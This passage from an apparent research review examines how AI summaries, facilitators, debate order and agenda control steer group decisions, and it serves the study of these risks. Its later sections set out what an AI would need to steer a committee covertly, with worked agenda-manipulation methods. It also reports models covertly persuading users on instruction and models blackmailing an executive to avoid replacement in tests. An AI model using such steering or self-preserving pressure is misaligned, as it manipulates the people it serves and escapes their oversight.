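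In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw one had attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation further in its direction, so the two summary groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart.

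The summaries that stressed harms also reduced people's support for related policies and their intention to act, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. But the two kinds did not differ statistically significantly in persuasive strength on any measure. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support. In a smaller experiment on product reviews, with 278 participants, *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that negative AI summaries had more influence than positive ones. Participants said they preferred user reviews, and often underestimated how much the AI summaries had influenced them.

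People can also pick up a slant from an AI that helps them write. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

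Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people, covering a wider range of issues. Biased autocomplete suggestions moved participants' attitudes towards the AI's position, and the information in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them beforehand or telling them afterwards made no difference.

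Noticing the bias may not help much either. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans divided a city's spare funds among four services, discussed the plan with a chatbot, and then revised it. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

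The three versions used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values or authority, but stressed different aspects of the budget. The conservative chatbot talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. About 54 per cent of the people who had a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and they shifted about as much as those who didn't, though Fisher and colleagues caution that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Unlike the summaries in JANUS, the chatbot's replies were not tied to a fixed set of facts, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift true statements alone would have produced.

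### When readers can talk to one another

All of these experiments tested people one at a time. A group that votes on the basis of a shared summary could be easier to sway. Suppose each of five members has a 45 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, independently of the others, and a slanted summary raises this to 55 per cent. The chance of a majority rises from 41 to 59 per cent, almost twice the increase for each member. With 25 members, it rises from about 31 to about 69 per cent. If members read summaries with different slants, some of these shifts would cancel out.

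Discussion could reduce the effect, as the endorsements did in Burnett and Kogan's experiments. One member who has read the original documents can tell the others what the summary played down. But Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups tend to discuss information that all their members already share, and can miss the best option when the case for it is scattered among them. When everyone has read the same summary, its contents become shared information, and anything it omits can be raised only by members who know it from elsewhere.

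If a summary leaves out a fact, a member can easily supply it by reading it out. Most of the summaries in JANUS left nothing out. To correct a summary that says "just $8,900", a member would have to persuade colleagues that this is a lot of money, and they may reasonably take that as her own opinion. Experiments with AI facilitators in live groups come closer to testing whether members succeed in correcting such wording.

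## What has been measured when AI systems take part in group decisions?

Researchers have put AI facilitators into hundreds of live group discussions. They have also run debates only among AI agents, which are easy to repeat with one thing changed, such as who speaks first.

### Three people, an AI and $7,200

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which 879 people helped to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. They met in groups of three in a text chat for three rounds, each covering three of the charities. In each round, members first entered a private split of the budget, then talked for five minutes, and then each entered a final split. Groups whose members' final splits were closer together had more say in the payout, which gave everyone a reason to look for agreement.

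In the first experiment, 68 groups worked in turn with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. Each model had the same short instruction to help the group explore its options and settle on an exact split. The second experiment, with 225 groups, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared two styles. A summarising facilitator recapped members' views and pointed out common themes. A questioning facilitator looked for problems such as hasty agreement or a silent member, and stepped in to address them. Each group also had one round with no facilitator. Both sets of instructions told the facilitator to stay neutral and not to introduce ideas of its own.

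The main question was whether facilitators helped groups agree. Agreement, measured from 0 to 100, rose by 28.9 points during discussions without a facilitator, by 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and by 26.4 with the questioning one. Neither style made a statistically significant difference. Facilitators had little room to increase agreement, because the median group without one finished at 100.

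The facilitators seemed to affect where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. An even split would give each charity about 33%, so the larger drop is about a sixth of an even share. Parisi and colleagues call this algorithmic steering. It could not show up in the agreement score, because three people can agree perfectly on any split.

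### How repeating a proposal might move money

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators changed how groups allocated money by restating the splits that members proposed, including extreme ones. A figure that one person mentioned in passing looks more like a serious option once the facilitator repeats it.

One of their transcripts shows how this could happen. A group was dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member had given the animal charities 40 per cent each and the orphans 20. Another had given everything to the animals, but said this could change. Gemini repeated both splits and asked whether there was room for the orphans or whether the group was "firm on focusing solely on animal welfare". The first member offered to move to 50 per cent for each animal charity. Gemini then proposed that split, asked twice more for confirmation, and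 announced a unanimous decision less than three minutes after opening the discussion. All three members had leaned towards animals from the start, so they might have reached the same decision anyway.

In another group, GPT-5 mini wrote the first options itself. It offered three splits, labelled "equal", "urgent need" and "prevention & long-term", and the first member to give any figures picked one of them. Its order for listing the charities then caused a mistake. A second member wanted 40 per cent for children, 40 for Sudan and 20 for the rainforest, and later typed this as "40-40-20". GPT-5 mini had listed the rainforest first, so it counted 40 per cent for the rainforest and 20 for Sudan, even after the member had added "20 for rainforest". Its last proposal, made four seconds before time ran out, averaged the three members' figures and gave the rainforest 21 per cent and Sudan 45. With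 the split that the second member apparently meant, the average would have been 14 per cent for the rainforest and 52 for Sudan.

Members entered their final splits privately, so they could ignore anything a facilitator had proposed.

### How strong is the evidence of steering?

Parisi and colleagues designed their experiments to measure agreement. Their analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and they did not choose the sample size for it. Nine charities and two styles of facilitator make eighteen comparisons, and we would expect about one of them to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

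Luck of that kind doesn't easily explain the result for the Global Fund for Women. The reported probability of so large a difference arising by chance is below 0.1 per cent, which would survive a standard correction for eighteen comparisons. The number of independent observations is a more serious concern. Each group discussed the fund in only one round, which leaves about 75 groups for each condition, and the three members of a group influence one another. If the test counted them as three separate observations, it overstated the strength of the evidence. The fund's share also depended on which two charities it was competing with, and these varied at random.

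The proposed mechanism doesn't fully fit the figures either. If restating members' splits changed the allocations, the summarising facilitator should have had the larger effect, but the questioning one did. Repetition could also raise a charity's share as easily as lower it. To lower the fund's average across many groups, the facilitators would have had to repeat mostly low proposals, or members would have had to take more notice of the low ones. An experiment could test this by having the facilitator repeat every proposal in some groups and none in others.

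Parisi and colleagues also report that Gemini raised an animal charity's share in the first experiment, compared with groups that had no facilitator. But every round in that experiment had a facilitator, so the comparison has to use rounds without one from the second experiment.

Neither experiment had human facilitators. A person who summarised the same discussions might have moved at least as much money. The results are therefore evidence that adding a facilitator can change a decision without anyone intending it, but they do not show whether an AI does this more than a human would.

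### What participants thought of the facilitator

In the transcripts of the second experiment, members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and the three people together wrote about one message fewer per round when they had one. Most participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many of them said this was because it had made sure everyone was heard.

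Parisi and colleagues also conclude that participants reported greater trust in the process in the conditions where the facilitators steered. Their evidence for this is weak, because the survey had no question about trust and its other ratings hardly differed. Average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions, and the average rating for feeling heard was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind of facilitator. The finding about preference does hold up, but the preference did not indicate that allocations had shifted.

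Those who preferred to talk without the AI mostly said that their group already agreed, or that the facilitator interrupted them.

### More facts, but the same decision

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, did include human facilitators. They asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were 30 facts about the cities, each favorable, unfavorable or neutral. Eldoron scored 6 when all the facts were counted, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only some of the facts, and those made Myloria look best. A group could discover that Eldoron was better only by pooling what its members knew, which Stasser and Titus had shown to be difficult.

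Some groups had no help, and others saw a message reminding them to share information. Others had a facilitator, which was either an ordinary participant without special training or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Neither kind of facilitator had any information about the cities. Their job was to get everyone to contribute and to keep a tally of pros and cons.

Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned about three more facts than groups with no facilitator, and two or three more than groups with a human facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39 per cent of the groups with no facilitator and 47 per cent of those with a human. GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for the human facilitators.

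None of this led to better decisions. Eldoron, the correct choice, won in 23 per cent of the GPT-4o groups, 30 per cent of those with a human facilitator and 31 per cent of those with no help, and these differences are not statistically significant. Most groups had heard enough to choose correctly. In 63 per cent of the GPT-4o groups, a simple count of the facts members mentioned would have put Eldoron first. The groups' choices followed what members said about Myloria more closely than what they said about Eldoron, so Myloria, the original favourite, kept its advantage even after the other facts came out.

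The two sets of experiments had different results, partly because they measured different things. Alsobay and colleagues measured participation by counting new facts, and found that GPT-4o made it more equal with no detectable change in the decision. Parisi and colleagues counted messages, and found that the charity facilitators changed the allocation but not participation. A choice among three cities also shows only large changes of opinion, because a member can warm to another city without switching to it. With about 70 groups in each condition, the eight-point gap between the GPT-4o groups and the unaided ones has a margin of error of about fifteen points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

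### An AI that writes the options

A facilitator has more control over the agenda if it also writes the statements the group votes on. Google DeepMind researchers built such a system and published their results in 2024. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people reach agreement through discussion. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains the design and discusses what using the system in public decisions would require.

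Members of a small group first write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, for example 32, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and shows members only the winner or the top few. Members rank what they see and write criticisms, and the system uses this feedback to produce a revised set in the same way.

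Participants in the 2024 experiments endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided after the process. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority views more weight than their share of the group. This is a systematic effect of the mediator on the text that groups approved, though some people may welcome it.

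The simulated election settles most of the agenda before any member votes. If it cuts 32 drafts to four, members never see the other 28. If the second model misjudges what members want, the system can drop the statement the group would have liked best. In the experiments, the election contributed more to the high level of endorsement than any other part of the system.

The Habermas Machine's result depends on the rule for combining its predictions. Suppose five members would give draft A scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and would all give draft B a 6. Draft A wins if the rule is to pick the highest average, but B wins if the rule is to pick the draft with the highest minimum score. Tessler and colleagues explored both kinds of rule in an earlier system. For the Habermas Machine they used rankings instead of scores, partly because a member could gain an advantage by exaggerating a score. They point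 out that an operator could change the rule, for instance to give minorities more weight, and they see the rule's being explicit and open to inspection as an advantage. Members benefit from this only if the operator tells them which rule is in use.

### Common ground and missing views

An AI that looks for common ground may push a group further in the direction it already leans. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared two AI participants, both built on DeepSeek-V4, in discussions of Dutch climate policy. A supportive AI summarised the conversation, pointed out common ground and suggested compromises. The other, which they call deliberative AI, identified which point of view was missing and argued for it. It drew those views from a national survey of more than 12,000 people.

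With the supportive AI, two of the four groups ended with a more extreme average opinion than they started with. The clearest case was a group where three of the four members already opposed the policy. With the deliberative AI, most groups moved towards the middle.

These results are only suggestive. The sixteen participants were all students on one master's course, and Xia and colleagues describe the findings as descriptive. They also held no discussions without an AI for comparison. Like-minded groups often become more extreme on their own, so the supportive AI may not have contributed to that change. The deliberative AI also has a power that a summariser lacks, because it chooses which opinion from outside the group to bring in.

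An AI can affect a group discussion without taking part in it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 391 groups of three. Some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot before they debated an American policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid. The chatbot, built on the open model Gemma 4, was instructed to stay neutral and ask people about their reasoning. Other participants reflected in writing or watched an unrelated video. Groups that had used the chatbot scored about 0.3 of a standard deviation higher on an established index of discussion quality.

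Participants who used the chatbot changed their opinions after talking to it, while the others changed theirs after talking to the group. Nothing suggests that this chatbot favoured a side, but a biased one would have influenced participants in private, where other group members could not hear or answer it.

### When the strongest agent speaks last

In *multi-agent debate*, several AI agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Developers use it to get more accurate answers than one model gives alone. Many of these systems contain a role with some power over the outcome. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that 38.4 per cent have a judge that produces the final decision and 21.9 per cent have a summariser. Some give both jobs to the same agent.

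Even without a judge, someone has to decide who speaks first. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested how much speaking order matters in teams of one stronger agent and two weaker ones, which were copies of the same model. The agents took turns for four rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the majority of their final answers became the team's answer. The stronger agent spoke first in every round in half of the comparison and last in every round in the other half. The 798 questions came from four multiple-choice reasoning tests.

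Xu and colleagues first recorded what each model answered on its own. They then selected the questions where the stronger and weaker models had disagreed and the team had settled on one of their two answers.

| | Stronger agent first | Stronger agent last |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements won by the stronger agent | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Team's answers that were correct | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Accuracy fell much less than influence. About 45 per cent of the questions involved a disagreement of this kind, so the order changed whose answer won on roughly one question in ten. On some of those questions, the weaker agents were right or both sides were wrong. The team was more accurate in either order than the stronger agent alone, which answered 62.3 per cent of questions correctly.

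When it went last, the stronger agent lost more of the disagreements, even though the other two read three of its contributions before giving their final answers. The result resembles that of the five-member committee that followed an adviser because the adviser had spoken first.

But the effect may not come entirely from speaking first. When the stronger agent spoke last, it faced two copies of the same model, which would often have agreed with each other. Some of its lost influence could be due to deference to a majority. Xu and colleagues kept the weaker agents next to each other to hold their relationship constant. A test with the stronger agent in the middle would help separate the two explanations.

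An agent's prompt also affected its influence. When Xu and colleagues told the stronger agent to be less agreeable, it regained 9.6 of the 21 points it had lost by speaking last, and the team's accuracy rose by 1.6 points. When they told it to be more agreeable, it lost another 11 points. Whoever writes the agents' instructions can therefore shift influence among them without changing the speaking order or the question.

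### Why another study found that the last view wins

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) appears to find the opposite. Debates did better when the correct view came last, and later views influenced the outcome more.

The two experiments changed different things. In the earlier one, agents produced their views independently, and the researchers then changed where those views appeared in the text that agents read before revising, without changing their content. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, agents responded to whatever had come before, so moving one agent in the speaking order also changed what the others wrote. When a strong argument comes first, the second and third speakers may adopt it, so the whole transcript supports it. If the same argument comes last, the transcript already contains two arguments for something else.

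Both findings could therefore be true. A coordinator that lists finished proposals in a digest might help a proposal by putting it last, while one that calls on agents one at a time might help the same proposal by calling on its supporter first. A person who checks for bias needs to know which of these the coordinator was doing.

Earlier research found that language models' votes depend on the order in which they see the options, as Kaesberg (2024) mentions in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, a thesis on debates among agents built on Llama 3. In Kaesberg's own experiments, longer discussions made the agents' answers worse, so when a debate stops could matter as well as who begins it.

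### A premium on speed

When agents act in real time, the order in which options arrive can depend on who is quickest. In 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which some AI agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. Every model they tested, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, strongly favoured the first offer it received, and replying fast gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

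This was not a group decision, because a shopping agent decides alone. The same tendency would matter in a group if a coordinator accepted the first workable plan from its agents, or if delegates voted for the first proposal that met their needs. An agent on faster hardware would then have an advantage, even though no procedural rule gave it one and nobody deliberately set the order.

It is unclear how far these order effects apply to current systems, because none of the experiments on facilitators or order used the leading models of late 2026. In the debates that Xu and colleagues ran, the two stronger models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, both built for speed and low cost. The weaker ones included GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and two small Mistral models. Xu and colleagues found that the stronger agent lost less influence by going last when it was much better than its teammates.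 But that result concerns the gap between agents in one team, so it doesn't show what would happen if all of them were more capable.

### How one word can redirect a committee

When an experimenter changes the order of speakers and gets a different decision, the order itself may not be the reason. Some AI committees are so sensitive that an unrelated change might also have altered the decision.

*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) studied a committee of five AI agents that discussed three ways to finance universal health coverage over 20 rounds. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step it scores the possible next tokens, and in this study it always chose the one with the highest score, so rerunning the committee without changes produces exactly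 the same discussion.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai altered the model's internal calculations at points where the two best tokens had nearly the same score. The alterations ranged from zero to the full size of the signal being altered. The text soon changed course in 604 of 5,120 trials, or 12 per cent. More than half of those cases came from the largest alterations. Without those alterations, the text changed course in 270 of 4,480 trials, or 6 per cent. The same range of alterations had no effect in the 2,560 trials where one token was well ahead.

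They then let the committee continue from 15 of the altered texts, with the same task and options each time. The later discussion differed in all 15, and in three the committee made a different final decision. Because the text had already changed in all of these cases, the three-in-fifteen figure doesn't show how often a stray word changes a committee's decision in practice.

The experiment changed the model's internal workings but not the speaking order or timing. It is relevant here because it shows how little researchers can learn from a single pair of runs. If a committee picks plan A under one agenda and plan B under another, the agenda may have caused the switch, or any change of wording might have caused it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by running each agenda many times with small variations.

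### Agents that bring their own opinion

Agents can also settle on an answer that none of them proposed at the start. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026), three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. Each agent listed the five diseases it rated most likely, with a probability for each. Then, for five rounds, it saw one other agent's answer and revised its own.

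Classic models of group opinion assume that people move towards an average of one another's views. If two agents start out 40 and 50 per cent confident in a diagnosis, they should stay between those figures. Some groups instead became more confident in the correct diagnosis than any member had been at first. To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu add a second pull, towards an *anchor*, which is a fixed belief that the agent brings with it:

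new belief = old belief + α × (neighbour's belief − old belief) + β × (anchor − old belief)

Here α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and β the strength of the anchor's. Suppose an agent is at 50 per cent, its neighbour at 40 and its anchor at 90, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.3. The neighbour pulls the agent down 2 points and the anchor pulls it up 12, so it moves to 60 per cent, higher than where either agent started.

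Anchors are not observed directly, so Pokharel and Dantu estimated them from some discussions and tested whether they helped to predict others. They clearly did for Llama 3.1 70B, accounting for 44 per cent of the variation in how beliefs moved, compared with about 5 per cent for the classic models. Adding an anchor did not improve the average prediction for Qwen3-32B and made it much worse for gpt-oss-20b, so it is doubtful that anchors describe those two models well.

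An anchor is a belief left over from training, as distinct from a preference someone planted in the model. Where anchors exist, they limit what an agenda setter can do, because agents drift back to them after hearing a well-placed argument. Anchors could also introduce a bias that nobody chose. Five agents built on one model may share much the same anchor, and their unanimous vote would then be one opinion counted five times.

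### A hidden preference and control of the agenda

Levine and Plott wanted a particular fleet for their flying club, and they wrote the agenda. No published experiment appears to have put an AI in that position, with both a preference the group doesn't know about and control over what the group votes on and when. Two experiments from 2026 each include one of these elements.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) gives an AI control over the final proposal. Three agents, all running on GPT-4.1, represent different constituencies and must choose one of eight plans or accept a fallback. One agent, the agenda setter, makes an opening offer, hears counteroffers from the other two, and then picks the only plan that goes to a vote. The agents played every game under both majority rule and unanimity. This is close to the situation Romer and Rosenthal analysed, where voters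 must take the setter's proposal or keep the default. But the setter openly serves its own constituency, as every agent in the game is meant to. It also makes only one final offer, so it can't lead the others through a series of votes.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) gives an AI the secret interest instead. Five agents choose a keynote speaker from four candidates. One agent, Claude Opus 4.7, has an undisclosed tie to the weakest candidate, a blogger with a large social media following. The other four are neutral models from several companies. All five rate the candidates privately, discuss them for two rounds and then rate them again. Claude can praise the blogger and rate the blogger highly, but it cannot control the list of candidates, the order of the stages or when discussion ends.

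## What would an AI need in order to steer a group on purpose?

Levine and Plott could steer their flying club because they wrote the agenda, had a rough idea of what the members wanted, could work out which sequence of questions would lead to a particular fleet, and cared which fleet won. An AI would likewise need access to the agenda, knowledge of the members' preferences, computing ability and a motive. A fifth condition, scale, affects how much harm it could do, because a single model could serve thousands of committees, while Levine and Plott had only one club.

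### Access to the agenda

Some company boards already use AI to help plan their agendas. In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent in boardroom work. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) cites a report in *The Times* that Lloyds executives and directors use it for agenda planning and for analysis before high-level meetings. Its role seems similar to that of the trustees' secretary, but with more duties. People presumably still approve the agenda, but an agent that drafts it can influence what they think to put on it.

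Most boards use AI for less than this. An executive whose firm administers around 30,000 board meetings a year told Birchall that boards mostly use AI to summarise papers and tidy up minutes. She added that some have reportedly used it to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job. Jørgensen (2026) reports in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that nearly half of public companies have not formally enabled AI in board activities.

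The best-known AI with a vote is SKAI, which Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, elected to its board on 26 September 2025. Marabai (2025) reported in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI can vote on strategic and financial decisions. It took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of the year, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

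SKAI has one vote among eight, so it changes a result only when the other members are almost evenly split. The fund also used AI in 2025 to analyse the matters before the board and prepare recommendations, which may well matter more than SKAI's vote. Sixteen of the board's 21 meetings that year were absentee votes, where members vote from their papers and have less chance to hear a colleague question a recommendation.

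Governments use AI to summarise what the public tells them. In May 2025 the British government announced that its tool Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, which officials then checked. The tool did not decide the policy, but ministers and officials read the themes instead of all the responses, so whoever groups the responses has some control over which options look popular.

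AI delegates have more formal power on Habermolt, a public website that Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe in *HABERMOLT*. Each delegate interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join debates without asking. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the statements competing to become the group's position, and can add a statement of its own. The site combines the rankings using a rule that picks the Condorcet winner when one exists, so a delegate would gain little from changing the order in which options are considered, but it can influence which options are available by adding a statement. By May 2026, 159 delegates had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates. Users can correct anything done in their name, but they may not know about most of these debates, though a weekly email shows them one recent action to review. Habermolt is a research platform, so its decisions have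 few practical consequences.

A draft bill in Delaware, the leading American state for company registration, would go further and eliminate the group by letting an AI agent manage a company with no directors, executives or employees. The AI would have to check each planned activity against limits coded into it beforehand. Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026) explains that the bill must wait for the legislature to return in January 2027.

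Different AI systems have access to different parts of group decision-making. One drafts agendas, another votes, and others write summaries or add options. None of these cases documents an AI that chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote.

### Knowing how members will vote

An AI that keeps a group's records has an advantage over Levine and Plott because it can draw on the group's past decisions. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) explains that SKAI, for example, analyses board decisions going back to 2008. But old decisions are a poor guide to present members. Nobody on the fund's board at the end of 2025 had joined before 2020.

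Language models can predict individual opinions better than chance but well short of perfectly. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched about 69 per cent of the people's answers to a long social survey. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers, so part of the shortfall reflects human inconsistency. In the same year, Jairo Gudiño and colleagues found that models predicted Brazilians' choices between policy proposals better than the assumption that each person would back the proposals of the candidate closest to their politics.

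That level of accuracy is less useful to an agenda setter than it sounds. Suppose a committee of five will split three to two, and an AI predicts each member's vote correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. It will predict the winning side correctly only about 65 per cent of the time. If its plan depends on three such votes in a row, it will predict all three correctly about 28 per cent of the time. Lopsided votes are much easier to predict, but majority cycles arise only in divided groups, such as the trustees, who split two to one on every pair of options.

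Following a live meeting is a different skill, and models are improving at it. *Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that speaks for an absent member. It keeps a running record of who holds which position, which questions are still open and what the group has already covered. An agenda setter would want much the same record. The researchers replayed 137 recorded meetings about designing a remote control and compared the prototype's contributions with what the person it stood in for had said. It recovered about 52 per cent of that person's contributions, twice as many as a model that had only the transcript and a briefing. Both ran on GPT-4o, so a current model might do better. However, the test only covered what people say in meetings, which does not always match how they vote.

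More information about a person doesn't automatically help. On Habermolt, delegates with longer notes on their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's, though Low and colleagues caution that people with long profiles may simply resemble one another.

### Steering without a forecast

A chair can sometimes do well without predicting anything. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, consider a committee that must rank all the options. For example, it might rank job candidates so that the offer can go to the second if the first declines. The chair has no vote but chooses which two candidates the committee compares next, and the winner goes higher on the list. The committee never votes on a pair that earlier votes have settled. If it has put A above B and B above C, then A goes above C, even if a majority would prefer C to A.

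Suppose the chair ranks four candidates A, B, C, D, from most to least favourite. Majorities prefer A to D, B to A, B to D, C to A, C to B and D to C, but the chair doesn't know this. The chair can use *insertion sort*, a standard method for putting lists in order. It starts with the chair's two least favourite candidates, then adds the others one at a time, ending with the favourite. Each new candidate faces the one at the top of the list, then the next one down, and so on until the new candidate wins.

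| Vote | Winner | List so far |
|---|---|---|
| C against D | D | D, C |
| B against D | B | B, D, C |
| A against B | B | B, D, C, with A somewhere below B |
| A against D | A | B, A, D, C |

The majority agrees with the chair on only two of the six pairs, A over D and B over D, but the final list follows the chair's order on four. B and A both rank above C without a vote against C, though C would have beaten either of them.

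Each newcomer faces the top candidate on the list first. If it wins, it moves ahead of everyone on the list, and if it loses, it falls behind only that candidate. If it started against someone lower down and lost, it would also fall behind higher candidates it could have beaten.

Curello and Sinander prove that insertion sort is *regret-free*, meaning that whatever the majorities turn out to be, no other order of votes would have given the chair a list that was better on some pairs and no worse on the rest. In that sense, the chair does as well as someone who knew every vote in advance.

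But a chair who cares about one pair more than the others could still use the information. An informed chair who only wants A to get the job would hold three votes, C against D, B against C and A against D, and get the list A, D, C, B. Without the information, this would be risky, because if the majority had preferred D to A, the same opening would have led to D, C, B, A, with A last.

If the majority preferences contain no cycle, every order of votes gives the same list, so the chair gains nothing by choosing the order. The proof also assumes that members would vote the same way on a pair whenever it came up. Curello and Sinander think this is reasonable even for strategic members, because a member who votes insincerely can never get a list that is better on some pairs and no worse on the others.

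An AI that runs the meeting could do this easily. It has to know its own preferences, see each result and choose the next pair. When a group needs only one winner, the AI can follow a simpler equivalent rule and put the options to the vote in order from its least favourite to its favourite.

### Finding an agenda that works

An AI that does know everyone's preferences still has to find the right agenda, and twenty options can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) shows that the AI doesn't need to try them all if members vote sincerely. Under the amendment procedure, an option can win with some agenda if a chain of majority victories leads from it to each of the others. The AI can start with the options at the far end of the chains and work back to the one it wants, as the setter did in the four-policy example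 by proposing *y*, then *x*, then *w*.

For the amendment procedure, the number of computing steps grows roughly with the number of voters times the square of the number of options, plus the cube of the number of options. Nine voters and twenty options take about 12,000 basic steps, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. The successive procedure, which stops at the first majority, needs even fewer.

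The problem gets harder when the AI doesn't know the voters' full rankings. Bredereck and colleagues prove that deciding whether an option could still win is then *NP-complete* under both procedures, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. This gives an ordinary committee little protection, because the difficulty comes with long lists of options. In theory, the problem becomes manageable again when the number of options is small and fixed.

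A better protection is that usually no agenda would change the winner. Bredereck and colleagues ran their methods on 135 sets of real rankings from Preflib, a public library of preference data. For each set, they counted how many options other than the original winner could win under some agenda.

| Average share of other options that could win | Three or four options | Five or more options |
|---|---|---|
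| Successive procedure | 15.7% | 8.1% |
| Amendment procedure | 0.0% | 3.5% |

The zero means that all 108 short lists had a Condorcet winner, which no reordering can defeat in a series of two-way votes. The successive procedure is more vulnerable because a Condorcet winner can lose if it comes up for a vote before the options that split its support have dropped out.

These figures are probably the most reassuring evidence about using order to steer a group, but they cover only order. Nobody had chosen the Preflib options to produce a cycle. An agenda setter who can leave out the Condorcet winner, bundle it with something unpopular or add another issue has many more ways to influence the outcome than one who can only reorder the options.

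### A reason to steer

Of the possible motives, an operator's instruction has the best evidence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes how, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. That one edit changed what Grok told people everywhere, but so clumsily that users noticed at once.

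Models will also follow subtler instructions. Velez and colleagues told DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 to argue against each user's position on an economic policy without arousing suspicion, and both did. The models in the JANUS experiments slanted their summaries after learning only what their employer hoped for, so an operator who wanted a particular decision would not need to ask for anything dishonest.

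There is less evidence that models have goals of their own, and most of it comes from contrived tests. In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which 16 models from several developers worked as email agents at fictional companies. Some blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, even when their instructions gave them no goal that conflicted with the company's. By analogy, the most worrying meetings would be those that decide whether to keep the AI assistant or give it wider powers. But blackmail in an invented crisis is very different from patiently arranging an agenda, and there appears to be no documented case of a model steering a real committee for its own ends.

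Training can also leave a model with leanings that nobody chose. A consistent leaning affects the outcome in the same way as deliberate steering, though it isn't on purpose in any ordinary sense. In 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between products, research papers and films using short descriptions, some written by people and some by AI. The models tended to pick the items that AI had described. An assistant with that tendency would favour AI-drafted proposals when choosing which ones to put to a vote.

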